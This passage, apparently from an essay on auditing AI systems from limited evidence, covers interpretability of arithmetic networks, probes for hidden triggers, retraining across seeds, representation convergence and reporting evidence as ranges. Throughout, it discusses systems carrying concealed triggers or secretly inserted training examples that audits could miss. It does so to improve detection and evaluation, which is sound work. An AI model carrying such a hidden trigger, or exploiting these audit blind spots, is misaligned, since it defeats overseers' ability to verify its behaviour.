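Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer, but the pizza score is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. This factor is 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

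Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in only one of the networks. An observer who saw only the final answers would have missed this.

The researchers also examined the networks' internal representations. The pizza procedure treats the two numbers symmetrically, so a small change to the representation of either should affect the score in the same way. The similarity of these effects was 99 per cent in the first network and 33 per cent in the second. Each network also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so one circle could compensate where another was weak. When the researchers kept only one circle in the first network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent and was zero for numbers at particular distances from each other, as expected if it used the pizza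 procedure.

Part of this explanation still relied on inputs and outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran one layer on every possible input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but did not explain how it does so.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that both procedures are versions of one more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits best across all the groups.

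Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two original networks. They found that the supposed clock network also contains the disc of midpoints that defines the pizza procedure. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on the paper's measures. They conclude that the clock procedure is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

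The differences measured in 2023 still exist, so the disagreement is partly about how large a difference must be to indicate a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva note that causal abstraction gives only a yes-or-no answer, so partial or imperfect explanations are hard to compare. The revision also shows that an explanation can pass several internal tests and still be wrong or incomplete, even for a one-layer network doing simple arithmetic.

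### Estimating risk with a probe

An observer who only wants to know how much harm a system will do may not need to identify its algorithm. Srivastava considers a probe of the system's internal values that flags likely triggers. If the probe correctly passes a share α₀ of ordinary inputs and correctly flags a share α₁ of triggers, its quality is

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1.

A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and one that guesses at random has a quality of 0. If *p* is the true share of triggers, the probe flags a share *q* = γ*p* + (1 − α₀) of inputs, so the observer can calculate

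*p* = (*q* − (1 − α₀))/γ.

Suppose a probe for the self-driving car correctly classifies 90 per cent of snowy drives and 90 per cent of other drives, so γ is 0.8. If it flags 18 per cent of drives as snowy, the true share of snowy drives is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10 per cent.

The observer also uses test inputs to estimate the average loss with and without the trigger, then combines these figures into an average loss in use. To get within ε_R of the true value with probability 1 − η, Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size of

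(18/(γ²ε_R²)) · ln(12/η).

With γ = 0.8 and both ε_R and η at 0.05, this is about 61,700 inputs from deployment and the same number from testing. Halving either the permitted error or the probe's quality would quadruple both numbers.

The result assumes that the observer has a random sample of inputs from deployment, which the black-box bounds did not allow. Much of the result's strength comes from this assumption. If the observer could measure the loss on each sampled input directly, about 740 inputs would be enough to estimate the average loss to the same precision without a probe. The probe is useful only when the observer can see what inputs the system gets in use but not how much harm results.

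The observer must also know how accurate the probe is. Suppose it flags 10 per cent of drives, and the observer believes that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary ones. The formula then gives an estimate of zero for the share of drives with snow. If the probe actually flags only 5 per cent of ordinary drives, the true share is about 6 per cent, and a larger sample would not reveal the error. Measuring the probe's accuracy requires a collection of known triggers, which an observer looking for an unknown trigger does not have.

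The proof also contains a mistake, which matters most when triggers are rare in testing. Suppose the car's average loss is 0.5 in snow and 0.1 otherwise, and one test in 1,000 involves snow. Almost all the tests the probe flags are then false alarms, and with the paper's correction for them, the estimated loss in snow is about 0.10 however many tests there are. For an owner who drives in snow half the time, the estimated average loss would be about 0.10, but the true figure is 0.30. To avoid this error, the tester would need many test drives already known to involve snow.

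## Adding assumptions that shrink the set of strategies

Any prediction about a state that an observer has never seen depends on an assumption. Suppose a system can follow any rule that assigns one of A actions to each state, and the record does not include state *s*. If a strategy fits the record, it still fits when only its action in *s* changes. The strategies that fit therefore come in groups of A that agree everywhere except in *s*, where each takes a different action. So exactly 1/A of the strategies that fit take each action in *s*, however long the record is.

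An observer who considers all these strategies equally likely can only guess what the system does in *s*. To do better, the observer has to exclude some strategies or give them unequal weights.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested a learner with no preference among rules. It had to learn a rule that gives a yes or no for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. It saw the answers for 64 combinations and picked at random among the 2^64 rules that fit them. Only about one in 220 billion of those rules is right on at least 58 of the other 64 combinations, and the learner did no better than chance. Neural networks trained on 64 answers did much better when the true rule was simple, so something about the networks must favour some rules over others.

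### Assuming that the strategy is simple

One way to favour simple strategies is to write each as a program and give a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each added bit halves the weight.

A rival that departs from the simple light's rule after one sequence of twenty presses takes more bits to describe, perhaps 5 to state that there is an exception and 20 to specify the sequence. The simple rule is therefore 2^25, or about 34 million, times as likely as any particular rival. But there are 2^20 rivals, so the odds against any exception are only 2^5, or 32 to 1. Testing half the sequences without finding an exception raises the odds only to 64 to 1.

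Before any tests, the probability that the light has an exception somewhere is about 3 per cent, while the probability that it has one at a particular sequence is about one in 35 million. The second figure applies to a user who presses buttons without knowing of any exception, but the first matters if somebody may know the sequence and enter it deliberately. Assuming simplicity can therefore justify confident predictions about ordinary use, but it gives much weaker grounds for ruling out a trigger.

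The odds also depend on the programming language. As Hernández-Orallo notes, switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, whatever is being described. A few bits hardly matter when two strategies differ in length by thousands of bits. But if introducing an exception took one bit instead of five, the odds against an exception would fall from 32:1 to 2:1.

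To test whether networks favour simple rules, Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it followed each time. They measured a rule's complexity by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. This approximately cancelled the exponential growth in the number of rules with complexity, so simple rules turned up about as often as complex ones. If every rule had been equally likely, almost all the rules recorded would have been complex.

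Drawing the network's starting weights from a wider range also weakened its preference for simple rules. Both versions of the network learned the 64 training answers perfectly, but the version with the weaker preference made more mistakes on the other 64 when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both did badly. Because the two versions had the same design, this is good evidence that the preference for simplicity caused the difference.

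However, these rules had only seven inputs, and the networks with the stronger preference often learned a rule simpler than the true one, which might leave out a real exception. A preference for simplicity also helps only in choosing among rules that fit the training data. If a developer trained a system on examples of a trigger, the rule without the trigger does not fit, so there is no reason to expect the network to learn it. An observer who has not seen the training data may wrongly favour that simpler rule.

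### Using knowledge of how the system was trained

Someone who knows how a system was trained can assume that it follows a strategy that such training usually produces. With the same data and enough computing power, they can retrain it with new random seeds and see what the resulting systems have in common. This helps exclude strategies that fit the sampled outputs but that training almost never produces.

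In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of an added final layer and the order of the training examples. On familiar kinds of sentences, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of the answers.

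The copies also had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions of this kind, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. But McCoy and colleagues found reasonably consistent results in five of their six main categories of unfamiliar sentences. Retraining therefore supported many predictions about unfamiliar inputs, but not about how the copies would handle sentences with the subject and object swapped.

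Larger models can each behave more consistently without agreeing with one another. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that could learn either of two grammatical rules, one based on word order and the other on sentence structure. For example, to turn "the boy who can swim is tired" into a question, a word-order rule might move the first auxiliary verb, "can", to the front, while the structural rule moves "is". On sentences where the rules differ, most models with three layers scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 per cent by following the structural rule, but some scored 0 by following the word-order rule, so the average score would describe none of these larger models.

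A later experiment with more copies had an even less predictable outcome. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The statements identified each city only by a string of characters, without its coordinates. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were all within 5 per cent of one another.

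Each model then learned to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The median accuracy on new questions of this kind was 89 per cent. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30 per cent. Low loss in the original training did not identify these 15, since only 2 of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss.

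A few retrained copies could easily miss such a minority. If 15 in 278 copies generalise well, three copies have an 85 per cent chance of including none of them, and an observer would need 55 copies for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. It compares models trained with three seeds in 3,264 test conditions covering various points of grammar, and the median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these results probably do not depend much on the seed, but three seeds are too few to rule out unusual outcomes.

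Looking inside a particular copy of a model may help determine which outcome its training produced. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), language models suddenly gained certain abilities when they learned the attention patterns a task needs, which determine the earlier words a model uses when processing each word. The paper builds on evidence that models of the same size, trained from different random seeds, may either solve a task reliably or fail completely, and that more seeds succeed at larger sizes.

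Changing the seed does not reveal every strategy that fits the training data. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) added penalties that pushed models to use different features of an image. The resulting models gave the same answers to most familiar questions about pictures while relying on different visual clues. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will work best elsewhere. For example, if most photographs of birds show them in the countryside, somebody has to specify that "bird" refers to the animal's shape, not the background. The assumption also has to suit the task, since preferring shape to colour would be a poor choice for traffic signs.

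Retraining can also mislead an observer who has an incomplete account of the original training. If someone secretly added examples containing a trigger, an observer who repeats the training without those examples will produce copies that don't respond to the trigger, however many seeds they try.

### Assuming that capable models converge

If capable models end up working in similar ways, an observer could study one and apply the findings to another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different networks are moving towards the same representation of the world. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses internally for an input. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same inputs close together.

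To measure this, Huh and colleagues found each input's nearest neighbours in two models and calculated the share that the models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although the vision models processed only pictures and the language models only their captions.

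Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this convergence. Under the contravariance principle, a network that has to do more tasks has fewer ways to do them all. Larger networks can also get closer to the best available solution, and a preference for simplicity may lead them to the same one. But the agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten for each input. Two unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs would share about 0.1, so the agreement is far above chance, but most neighbours still differ. They also say that special-purpose systems might not converge.

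Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) point out that larger models can appear more similar by chance. Wider layers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated representations, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and used the resulting scores as a baseline.

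The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. One such measure's correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how far apart the inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates closeness relations from distances, and measures these relations partly with the tree that connects all the inputs with the smallest total link length.

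*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that these disagreements come partly from the tests. The correction can remove a trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. At fixed layers, the corrected scores still rose with the size of the language model, so it remains open whether whole representations converge. The tree adds little to the neighbour test. In the pairs of models Shi and colleagues studied, about 88 per cent of the links both trees shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

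Agreement on neighbours also falls sharply when researchers use more inputs, at least partly because the test becomes stricter. The ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a dog might be other dogs in a set of 1,000, but dogs of the same breed in the same pose in a set of a million. Agreement stayed nearly constant in several of Shi and colleagues' comparisons when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

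Comparisons of outputs also give mixed results. In the experiment by Fehlauer and colleagues, copies of the larger language models converged overall, but even they ended up less alike on rare words than they were before training. Copies agreed more on words such as "the" than on nouns and verbs, which usually carry more of a sentence's meaning.

Two systems with identical representations can still have different strategies, because they can turn the representation into actions in different ways. If a representation gives every state a different value, any rule that assigns actions to states can be rewritten as a rule that assigns actions to those values. Assuming that two systems share this representation therefore rules out no strategies.

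A shared representation is more informative when the observer also knows how the system learned to use it. Yang and Park trained two of their weak models to imitate the outputs of a strong one before teaching them to calculate angles. The weak models already agreed with the strong model on 81 per cent of its most likely next characters, and the imitation raised this slightly, but their accuracy on questions mixing the regions stayed at about 7 per cent. When Yang and Park instead made the weak models match the strong one's representation, accuracy rose to 28 and 27 per cent, still below the strong model's score of at least 40 per cent. A representation can therefore affect what a model learns to do on unfamiliar inputs.

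Most studies of convergence concern images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied it in models of how actions change a situation, which are closer to what an observer needs to predict a strategy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require a more active, task-based analysis.

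### Designing the system to stay close to a reference

Developers can also make an assumption true by design, for example by limiting a machine's memory to bound its number of extra states. Shihab and colleagues consider a different method, which rewards a system for staying close to a reference strategy. If V(π) is the ordinary score of strategy π, its adjusted score is

V(π) − λ · D(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the total variation between the two strategies' occupancy measures, which ranges from 0 to 1.

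The theorem assumes that the reference is one of the permitted strategies and achieves the best possible ordinary score, V*. It gives an upper bound on how far any strategy with a nearly optimal adjusted score can be from the reference.

1. The reference pays no penalty, so its adjusted score is V*. No strategy can do better.
2. A strategy at distance D from the reference has an adjusted score of at most V* − λD.
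3. If its adjusted score is within α of the best, λD can be at most α. The distance is therefore at most α/λ.

Shihab and colleagues checked this on a 6 by 6 grid with 252 shortest routes. The reference goes right five times and then down five times. Its closest rival turns down one square early, steps right and rejoins it. Two of the ten steps differ, so the distance is 0.2. With α = 0.01, the number of routes falls as the penalty rises:

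| Penalty λ | Largest distance allowed | Shortest routes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 252 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

A penalty on randomness would not have this effect. None of the 252 routes involves any randomness, so they would all remain tied.

If λ is at least αH, every remaining strategy is within 1/H of the reference, and the Rashomon capacity falls to zero bits. More than one strategy can still remain. With a horizon of 10, for example, strategies can differ from the reference by up to 0.1. A robot that copied its reference except for blocking a fire door in one run in 1,000 would differ from it by no more than 0.001. Excluding such rare differences takes a much larger penalty. For the hidden-branch task with 1,024 branches, the condition requires λ to be about 164 when α is 0.01, although the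 best possible ordinary score is 1. The penalty also has no effect on what a system would do in states it never reaches.

The proof requires the reference to score as well as possible, but not to be safe. In the hidden-branch task, every candidate is optimal, including one that takes its unusual action only on branch 700. If a developer chose that candidate as the reference, a large enough penalty would exclude every candidate that doesn't take the unusual action on that branch. Someone therefore has to establish that the reference behaves acceptably before it is used, which may be as hard as auditing the original system.

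The method can still save work if developers find a reference simple enough to check thoroughly and use it for many systems. They would also need evidence that each trained system's adjusted score is close to the best possible. Shihab and colleagues note that in large systems this requires reliable estimates of the distance between occupancy measures, and a modest sample of outputs could easily miss the rare differences that matter most.

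## Reporting what the evidence has and has not established

An observer may make every assumption they can defend and still find that several strategies fit the evidence. They can then report the range of answers those strategies allow instead of picking one. Economists call this *partial identification*, and Manski (2026) explains the method in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. A survey with missing answers shows how it works.

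Suppose 80 per cent of a random sample answer a question and 60 per cent of those say yes. The known yes answers make up 48 per cent of the sample. If everyone who stayed silent would have said no, the true figure is 48 per cent. If they would all have said yes, it is 68 per cent. In general, if a share *u* of cases is unobserved and the rate among the observed cases is *r*, the overall rate lies between

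(1 − *u*)*r* and (1 − *u*)*r* + *u*.

The width of the range equals the share of people who didn't respond, so a larger survey won't narrow it if the same proportion doesn't respond. Assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents gives a single figure, 60 per cent, but that assumption may be hard to defend. Stronger assumptions can give a more precise answer but make it harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

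Some assumptions narrow the range of possible values without reducing it to a single value. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. If all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. The narrowest range, 40 to 70, does not affect this result. If the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption that the groups have the same chance would have been wrong.

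Many researchers dislike answers given as a range. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey responses, but he later judged its error limits too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range is a reason to admit that the evidence is weak. He also rejects choosing the simplest theory that fits, because he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler theories are more often true. For neural networks, the experiments by Mingard and colleagues provide some support for that belief. An observer can therefore assume simplicity, but should also report the range without that assumption.

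### A delivery robot with 24 unseen states

A delivery robot has six yes-or-no sensors, which detect an obstacle ahead, a person nearby, a parcel on board, a low battery, darkness and a wet floor. Their readings can combine in 64 ways, and for each combination the robot drives on, turns or stops. An observer assumes that the robot never acts at random and responds only to its current readings. The observer has seen how it acts for 40 combinations. That leaves 24 combinations with three possible actions each, so 3^24, or about 282 billion, rules fit the record.

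The observer wants to know whether the robot stops in all 32 states where it senses an obstacle. The observer has seen 28 of them, and the robot stopped every time. In the other four, the battery is low, the floor is wet and it is dark. The robot has three possible actions in each of these four states, which makes 81 combinations, and it stops in all four states in only one combination. The claim that the robot always stops for an obstacle holds in 1 of every 81 rules compatible with the observations. This fraction is the probability that the claim is true only if all those rules are equally likely.

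If the four unseen states make up at most 2 per cent of the robot's steps in use, it fails to stop for a sensed obstacle on between 0 and 2 per cent of steps. This is the survey formula with *r* = 0 and *u* = 0.02. The 2 per cent limit has to come from knowledge of actual use, because a condition that is rare in tests can be common in use, like the snow in Srivastava's self-driving car example. The limit also has to hold for every remaining rule, since the robot's actions can affect how long it stays in a state.

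Suppose the robot senses an obstacle on 30 per cent of its steps. The range then depends on the assumptions as follows.

| What the observer assumes | Steps on which the robot may fail to stop for an obstacle |
|---|---|
| It responds only to current readings and ignores darkness | 0% |
| It responds only to current readings, and the four unseen states make up at most 2% of steps | 0 to 2% |
| It responds only to current readings | 0 to 30% |
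| It may also respond to earlier steps | 0 to 30% |

If darkness makes no difference, the claim is settled, because the robot stopped in the lit counterpart of each unseen state. This would be a poor assumption if the robot relied on a camera. If the robot has memory, its behavior is uncertain even in the 28 observed states, since it might act differently there after another sequence of steps.

Four queries would settle the claim without assuming anything about darkness. Each puts the robot in front of an obstacle on a wet floor, in the dark and with a low battery. Suppose the four states account for the following shares of the robot's steps, regardless of what it does in them.

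| Other conditions | Share of steps | Range left if the robot has stopped every time so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel, nobody nearby | 1.3% | 0 to 0.7% |
| No parcel, nobody nearby | 0.4% | 0 to 0.3% |
| Parcel, person nearby | 0.2% | 0 to 0.1% |
| No parcel, person nearby | 0.1% | 0% |

One failure to stop would disprove the claim, but proving it takes all four queries, because the robot could stop in three states and drive on in the fourth. Starting with the most common state narrows the range fastest, to 0 to 0.7 per cent if the robot stops there and 1.3 to 2 per cent if it doesn't. Someone worried about injuries might start with the states where a person is nearby. Identifying the whole rule would take 24 queries.

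### Claims that every good model supports

All 282 billion rules give the robot the same actions in the 40 observed states, so the observer can report those actions without choosing a rule. Researchers apply the same idea to Rashomon sets, whose members only have to perform about equally well.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, calculate how much good models can rely on a feature. They shuffle the feature's values across cases and divide a model's loss after shuffling by its loss before. A result of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means shuffling doubles its loss. The range from the lowest to the highest result among all good models in a class is the *model class reliance*.

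They used it to study COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They looked for models that predicted the COMPAS scores of 3,373 Florida defendants with at most about 10 per cent more loss than a reference model. Across these models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony together ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on age and criminal record than on race and sex.

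Applying this to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that the class contains a good model with the same reliance as COMPAS. In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, the method tolerated moderate errors in the choice of class but failed with larger ones. More data generally made these failures worse, because the estimates narrowed around a wrong value. Low reliance on race would not prove that the score is fair, since the number of prior offences can partly stand in for race where police arrest some groups disproportionately.

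A similar approach works for rankings. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on artificial data with four features. For one prediction, four networks gave feature 2 more weight than feature 1, and the fifth did the reverse. Averaging the five would rank feature 2 above feature 1. But the fifth network was the second most accurate, and the formula that generated the data treated the two features identically. Laberge and colleagues therefore leave them unranked and report only that both matter more than feature 3, which held for all five networks. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided.

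They also compared two defendants from the COMPAS data. A 22-year-old African-American with no prior offences had a risk score of 6, while a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences had a score of 3. Good models disagreed about whether race raised the younger defendant's score relative to the older one's, but they all gave age the largest role. However, those models used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137.

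Laberge and colleagues would withhold a claim even if 999 good models supported it and one contradicted it, because the data do not rule out any model good enough to be in the set. Majority votes can also produce circular rankings. Suppose three models rank features as age–income–education, income–education–age and education–age–income. Two of the three put age above income, two put income above education, and two put education above age.

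Researchers can examine only a sample of the neural networks that perform well, and the sampled networks may agree on a case where the full set does not. In an example from Jain and colleagues, ten people compete for five places, and six of them are qualified. Two models each select four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 60 equally good selections of this kind, and the two models show only two of them. Researchers who sample models should report that "all the models we found agree" and explain how they looked for disagreement.

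### What a report should contain

The robot's case needs six entries.

| Part of the report | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Class of strategies assumed | Fixed responses to the current readings of six sensors |
| What counts as the same strategy | The same action in all 64 states |
| How the inputs were chosen | A log of ordinary work, with no inputs chosen by the observer |
| What survives | 3^24 rules, which agree on 40 states |
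| Limits on the claim that matters | Fails to stop on 0 to 2% of steps, if the four unseen states make up at most 2% |
| Most informative next query | Obstacle, wet floor, darkness, low battery, parcel, nobody nearby |

A reader who rejects one of these assumptions can then work out which conclusions to reject with it. The report should also state how finely the observer could distinguish actions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that an evaluation can certify only what the evaluator can tell apart. If a robot's log records its position only to the nearest ten centimetres, the robot could appear to have stopped while it is creeping towards a person.

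Published evaluations of AI models often omit much simpler information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2 per cent of pairs of model and benchmark, all the results came from a single party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases. Some of the missing settings may be in documents outside the researchers' sources, but a reader of the published score would still have to find them.

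### Common errors and how to spot them

A report that treats a failed search as proof typically states that testers "found no violations" but omits which inputs they tried and how often the same search finds violations known to exist. Behavioural tests do not measure what a model does outside the tested conditions, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This gap matters in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

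Counting steps as independent trials makes error rates look misleadingly small. After 100 runs of 1,000 steps with no violations, an observer who makes this mistake would report with 95 per cent confidence that violations occur on less than 0.003 per cent of steps. The evidence supports only the conclusion that less than 3 per cent of runs contain a violation. A report that gives the number of steps but not the number of runs may contain this mistake.

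A report can also easily present one explanation that fits the evidence as the only one. An engineer might write that the obstacle sensor overrides all the others, and show that this explains all 28 stops. But the same rule with an exception for wet floors in the dark when the battery is low also explains them all. The engineer should name the closest rival explanation they tested and the observation that ruled it out. Otherwise, the fit shows only that the explanation is possible.

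Manski lists several related errors. Two experts may publish confident predictions that contradict each other because they made different assumptions, or an advocate may choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want. In both cases, redoing the calculation with the other side's assumptions shows how much of the answer came from the data.

### Acting when several strategies remain

A fleet owner may have to decide whether to use the robots before anyone has run the four queries. Suppose the owner can fit a speed limiter that makes failures to stop harmless. With the limiter, the fleet saves €4,000 a month. Without it, the fleet saves €10,000 a month, minus €5,000 for each percentage point of steps on which the robots fail to stop. *Regret* is how much less a choice earns than the best choice would have earned.

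| Choice | Savings if the robots never fail | Savings if they fail on 2% of steps | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limiters | €10,000 | €0 | €4,000 |
| Limiters on all robots | €4,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Limiters on 40% of robots | €7,600 | €1,600 | €2,400 |

Under *maximin*, a worst-case rule, the owner picks the option with the best worst outcome, which is to fit limiters on all the robots. Under *minimax regret*, the owner picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An owner who has to treat all the robots alike would then fit no limiters. One who can divide the fleet would fit them on 40 per cent, which balances the regret from too much caution against the regret from too little. If limiters reduced the savings to zero, doing without them would be at least as good at every possible failure rate, so the owner wouldn't need either rule.

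To use an average-case rule, the owner must assign a probability to each possibility. If all the compatible rules are equally likely, the robots fail in two thirds of the unseen cases on average, or on 1.33 per cent of steps. The expected savings without limiters are about €3,333, so the owner should fit limiters. But an owner who is 90 per cent sure that the robots always stop, and otherwise expects the worst, would expect to save €9,000 without limiters. Under an average-case rule, the decision therefore depends on the same kind of assumption that the observer avoided by reporting a range.

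Testing may be better than any of these choices. If a robot fails to stop in the most common of the four unseen states, the fleet would save at most €3,500 without limiters, so the owner should fit them. If it stops, the fleet would save at least €6,500 without them. One query is therefore enough to make the decision, although proving that the robot always stops takes four. Under minimax regret, the query is worth buying for the first month alone if it costs less than €2,400. Under a strict worst-case rule, it is not worth even €1, because the worst outcome after testing is €4,000 minus the cost of the query.

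Manski thinks these rules can lead to a reasonable choice but cannot guarantee the best one. He leaves society to decide how heavily an injury should count against savings, since that is a question of values, while researchers supply the range of possible outcomes. The rules also assume that this range includes the truth. If the robots respond to earlier steps as well as to their current sensors, they could fail on far more than 2 per cent of steps, and even the owner's "worst case" would be too optimistic.
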